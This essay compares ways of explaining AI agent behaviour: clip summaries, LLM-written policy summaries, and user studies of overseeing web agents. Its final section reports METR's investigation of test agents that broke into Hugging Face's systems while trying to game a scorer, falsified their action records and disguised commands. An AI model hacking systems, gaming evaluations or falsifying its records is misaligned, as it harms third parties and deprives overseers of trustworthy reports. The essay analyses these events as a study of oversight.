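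Dodge (2022), in *Position*, takes a strict view of a similar practice, explaining a program's decision by listing past cases that resemble the present one. This is accurate for a program that decides by looking up its nearest past cases, but few programs work that way. If a developer explains any other kind of program like this, Dodge says, "you are lying to people", even though every case listed is real. He holds the explainer responsible for what the form of the explanation implies as well as for what it states.

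He also borrows the idea of a burden of proof from law. The evidence in an explanation should be strong enough for the claim people will use it to support. He thinks "mere speculation" is too low a standard and "absolute certainty" an unattainable one. By this test, the five warehouse clips might support the claim that the robot usually stops for staff in vests, but they are far too weak to show what it would do for anyone else.

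If the supplier had written "it stops because it recognises people", the manager could have asked for evidence beforehand and would have had a false statement to complain about afterwards. The supplier showed her clips instead, so she put the claim into words herself, possibly without telling anyone.

### A dispute over examples

In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft recommends showing examples to users who want to know why a system did something. The designer finds past cases similar to the user's own, shows a varied selection and lets the user ask for more. Microsoft suggests this when a full explanation would be too complex or when regulations require an explanation. The benefits it lists include building trust and enabling the user to "quickly understand the system's reasoning". It warns against showing too many or too few examples and against using measures of similarity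 that mean nothing to users, but doesn't warn that users may draw a wrong conclusion about the system's reasoning.

Dodge thinks designers should generally avoid explanations by similar cases, for four reasons. The first is that people dislike them. Two studies, one by Dodge and co-workers, compared four styles of written explanation, and people judged this style to be the worst or the least fair. He also cites a review of 1,102 papers on explaining by example, which found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

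His second reason is that similarity is a poor guide. A small difference between two cases may or may not change the decision, depending on how close the first case was to being decided the other way. Cases that look alike in a program's data may also differ in something the data leave out.

Third, the examples are weak evidence for a strong claim and can even contradict it. Dodge and co-workers tested explanations for a program that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. A typical explanation was that the training data contained 10 people identical to the offender, of whom 6 had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the program predicted.

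Dodge's last reason is practical. A designer may not have the past cases or may not be allowed to show them. For instance, if a delivery robot botches a delivery to Alice, it is unclear whether she should be able to see how it handled other people's deliveries.

Microsoft and Dodge disagree less than they seem to. Microsoft recommends showing each example with its own explanation, while Dodge criticises using examples as the only explanation, as policy summaries do with clips.

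Only some of Dodge's objections apply to clips. A clip shows what the agent did, and doesn't imply that the agent decides by comparing cases. His point about similarity does apply when the viewer predicts what will happen in a new situation. For example, a visitor looks much like a member of staff to the manager, but the robot treats the two differently because the visitor isn't wearing a vest.

The objection about weak evidence applies fully to clips, which may be worse in this respect than the explanations Dodge tested. One of his participants thought an explanation unfair because it compared the offender with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The participant could see how weak the evidence was because the explanation included the numbers. A viewer shown five clips without numbers can't judge the evidence this way.

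Dodge illustrates what is missing with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer gives a fact about banks. If he had said "I wanted the money in the bank", the questioner would have learned something about Sutton. A viewer shown a clip of Sutton walking into a bank would have to supply both the fact that banks hold money and the fact that he wanted it.

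### Letting a language model write the summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir designed a program, SySLLM, to relieve viewers of this work. They described it in a 2025 preprint, *SySLLM*, and published the final version in 2026. The program records each step of an agent's games in words, for example that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left, along with the agent's next move and the rewards it has collected. It then gives a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the notes from 50 games and a description of the agent's task, and asks it to write a concise summary of the agent's policy.

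The model's summary varies each time, so the program generates ten. It converts each into a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then averages the ten lists. The researchers observed that summaries near the average tended to be general and those far from it more specific, so the program selects the fifth closest to the average. In the final version, they also tried a longer game, Crafter, in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. Its records can be too long for the model to process at once, so the program summarises them in parts and then summarises those summaries.

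According to its summary, the short-sighted agent follows a "right-wall method", moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. Also according to the summary, what the agent can see at that moment heavily influences its decisions, and it reacts only to nearby objects. This is correct, and it gives the viewer an explanation she would otherwise have had to think of herself.

The program does only some of the viewer's work. It reads all 50 games instead of a few chosen moments, and can find patterns across far more games than most people would watch. But it doesn't test what the agent would do in other circumstances. If several reasons fit the record, the summary may give only one, and the reader can't see which others the model could have given.

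The model may also take the reason from the description of the task. In one environment, the agent had to open a red door and a blue door. The model wrote that the agent "prioritizes opening the red door before the blue door, optimizing reward accumulation." The record can show which door came first, but the remark about reward is an interpretation, and the model had already been told what the task was. If it had been given the CoinRun agent's training levels and told that the task was to collect the coin, it would very likely have written that the agent was trying to get the coin. A newer model might write better summaries, but it would have the same problem if given the same records.

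### Why people preferred the text

Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a study with 192 participants. Each participant watched a two-minute video of whole games played by either the short-sighted agent or one with a wider view. They then saw both the written summary and a highlights video, in varying order, and rated them on eight qualities, including clarity and usefulness.

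The text scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the strongest preference for text. Some participants complained that they had to interpret the clips themselves. One wrote that interpreting the video was "based on my view which is subjective". Another had noticed the agent turning corners for no apparent reason and wrote that "the summary explains why."

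The text may not have explained why the agent acted as it did. "It turns right when it meets a wall" makes the turns less puzzling, but it describes a habit without giving the reason for it. Another participant claimed to have learned from the text about the "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. Nobody had written such a rule, because the agent had learned its behaviour by trial and error. The participant had mistaken a description of a pattern for a description of the mechanism, a kind of mistake that viewers of clips also make.

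The text also had an advantage in the comparison because it gave people something new. They had all already watched two minutes of the agent's play, and the highlights only gave them more video. The result shows that people like to have a written account alongside a video, but not how they would have judged the text alone.

In a second task, participants received either written summaries or highlights videos of three agents, and matched each one to the right agent by choosing from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and they didn't differ significantly on any of the three questions (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the short-sighted agent, people with written summaries were significantly more confident than people with highlights videos, but not significantly more accurate.

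Admoni and colleagues concluded that people did about as well or better with the text. But with three questions and fewer than 200 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction, so the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence that the two groups were equal. The task also didn't require participants to understand reasons. Participants with the text could match "turns right at walls" to a video of an agent doing that, and participants with clips could match one style of movement to another.

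### Experts who were viewers too

To check whether the summaries were true, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who had experience training such agents. For each agent, three experts watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summary under much the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them. A claim scored 1 if it matched, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't.

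Recall measures how much of an expert's account the model's summary covered. If an expert made four claims and the summary contained two fully and one partly, recall was 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Precision measures how many of the model's claims the experts accepted. To calculate it, the researchers showed each expert the model's claims that were missing from the expert's own account and asked whether they agreed with them.

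Average recall rose from 0.814 in the preprint to 0.840 in the final version, and average precision rose from 0.819 to 0.839. The averages rose because the final version added two agents from Crafter with high scores. The scores for the original six agents stayed the same.

These are good scores, but the experts were themselves viewers inferring an agent's strategy from a video, so high precision means that they and the model interpreted the behaviour in the same way. Experts who watched CoinRun levels with the coin at the end might well have accepted "it goes for the coin", in which case a false summary would have scored full marks. Seeing the model's claims may also have made the experts more likely to agree.

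The experts didn't always agree about what was worth mentioning. For the agent with the wider view, the same summary covered 50% of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

All the experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." Admoni and colleagues treat the claim as a likely hallucination by the model. That is plausible, but a video can't show whether an agent is checking for something, so the experts might have rejected the claim even if it were true. Claims about what goes on inside an agent matter most for understanding its reasons, but they are the hardest to confirm in this kind of test.

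Even so, the claim was stated in words, so the experts could reject it. If a highlights video had given a participant the same false idea, nobody would have known without asking.

### True clips and false sentences

A sentence stating the agent's reason can be false, whereas a genuine clip can only mislead. The sentence may also persuade people just because it saves them from thinking of alternatives. How far to trust it depends on where it came from. The reward bars in the Pacman study showed the values that determined each move, whereas SySLLM's language model had no access to the agent's values and worked from a record of its behaviour.

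A stated reason is useful to a viewer with time to investigate, even if it may be wrong, because she can test it. If the stated reason is that the agent reacts only to nearby objects, she can ask to see what the agent does when the key is in front of it but far away. The preprint suggests adding clips of each pattern that the text describes, so that readers can compare the description with the behaviour. This would expose invented patterns, but it wouldn't expose a wrong reason for a real pattern if every clip fitted that reason. To expose a wrong reason, the developer would have to look for clips that might contradict it.

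Some written explanations describe what would have changed the decision, such as a different age or criminal record. Dodge lists this as one of three styles that appear to work better than explanations that cite similar cases, though he prefers visual explanations such as charts. For the short-sighted agent, such an explanation might be "it would have turned left if the key had been on the next square". The viewer would learn something about the agent's reason, and a developer could check the explanation by moving the key.

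### Agents that describe their own reasoning

Many newer agents are language models that use tools, for example to browse the web. As they work, they write out what they are doing and why, so a record of their behaviour contains stated reasons as well as actions. People who check the record have to judge both.

The amount of text is itself a problem. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to such agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. The participants generally completed the tasks, but two of the main difficulties were that the agents communicated far too much and that they relied on users' trust without giving users grounds for it.

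*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the records of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies were about whether people would notice errors in the agent's work, not whether they understood its goals, but participants often relied on the agent's stated reasoning.

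In the first study, participants used the agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza. One participant added side dishes to the order and believed, from reading the agent's log, that the basket held three items, but it held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

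The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text explained its answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was used with different tasks, which may also have contributed to these differences.

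Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". This participant judged whether the plan made sense, but an agent can still make mistakes when carrying out a sensible plan. People may make a similar error when they judge an agent's reason by whether they would have had the same one.

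Participants in this study could answer that they had too little information to decide. During the study, the researchers realised that this was a valid answer for several tasks. In the third study, participants could answer only yes or no.

For that study, the researchers built a display that linked a checklist to the full record and compared it with the ordinary display. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed: they made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the ordinary one. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their average confidence when accepting wrong answers was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. With so few participants, the size of this increase is very uncertain.

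The new display may have made people overconfident because its ticks looked like an independent check but were partly based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed the requirement as met.

Participants in these studies also wanted to know what the agent hadn't done, such as which sources it had never opened. One said they were trusting the model to do a complete search but "can't really check that". Viewers of clips have the same trouble imagining what they weren't shown, and a longer record of the agent's steps doesn't remove it.

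### An investigation into a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to find out, among other things, why they did it. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

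METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their private reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" the wish to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

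Many agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning they gave for this was always about deceiving the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. To someone who watched only the agents' actions, the falsification would have looked like an attempt to hide from people, and that viewer would have had to guess at the agents' false belief.

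METR had reasons to be careful with what the agents wrote. At least 96 of the records contained steps in which an agent had made one command appear in place of another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. This makes such records less reliable than clips of Pacman, because Pacman can't alter the clips. But the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their private reasoning. One wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts, and an agent that doesn't expect readers has less reason to tailor its reasoning to them.

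Most of the records were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have other AI agents read them and pick out passages to inspect. METR describes these readers as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had described a harmful software change in innocent terms, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR therefore warned that its picture of the agents' reasoning might be too charitable.

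Selection was a problem here too, but METR could take steps to reduce it. It began with about 285 records that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later received a broader set that covered agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They revised their report substantially as the data improved.

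Readers of the public report see only a small selection of the evidence. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so METR had to paraphrase the others. But METR tells readers how it obtained the records, what was missing and how far it trusts its own conclusions.

METR stated some of the agents' reasons without hedging. It wrote that agents joined the attack because they believed it would help the group's efforts and were inclined to help their "peers". It left open where this inclination came from. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work together in some situations, but investigating this was outside METR's remit.

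METR also could not test its account of the motive on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model down. The obvious experiment would have been to tell new copies of the model, truthfully, that nothing would check how they got their answers, and see whether they still targeted Hugging Face.
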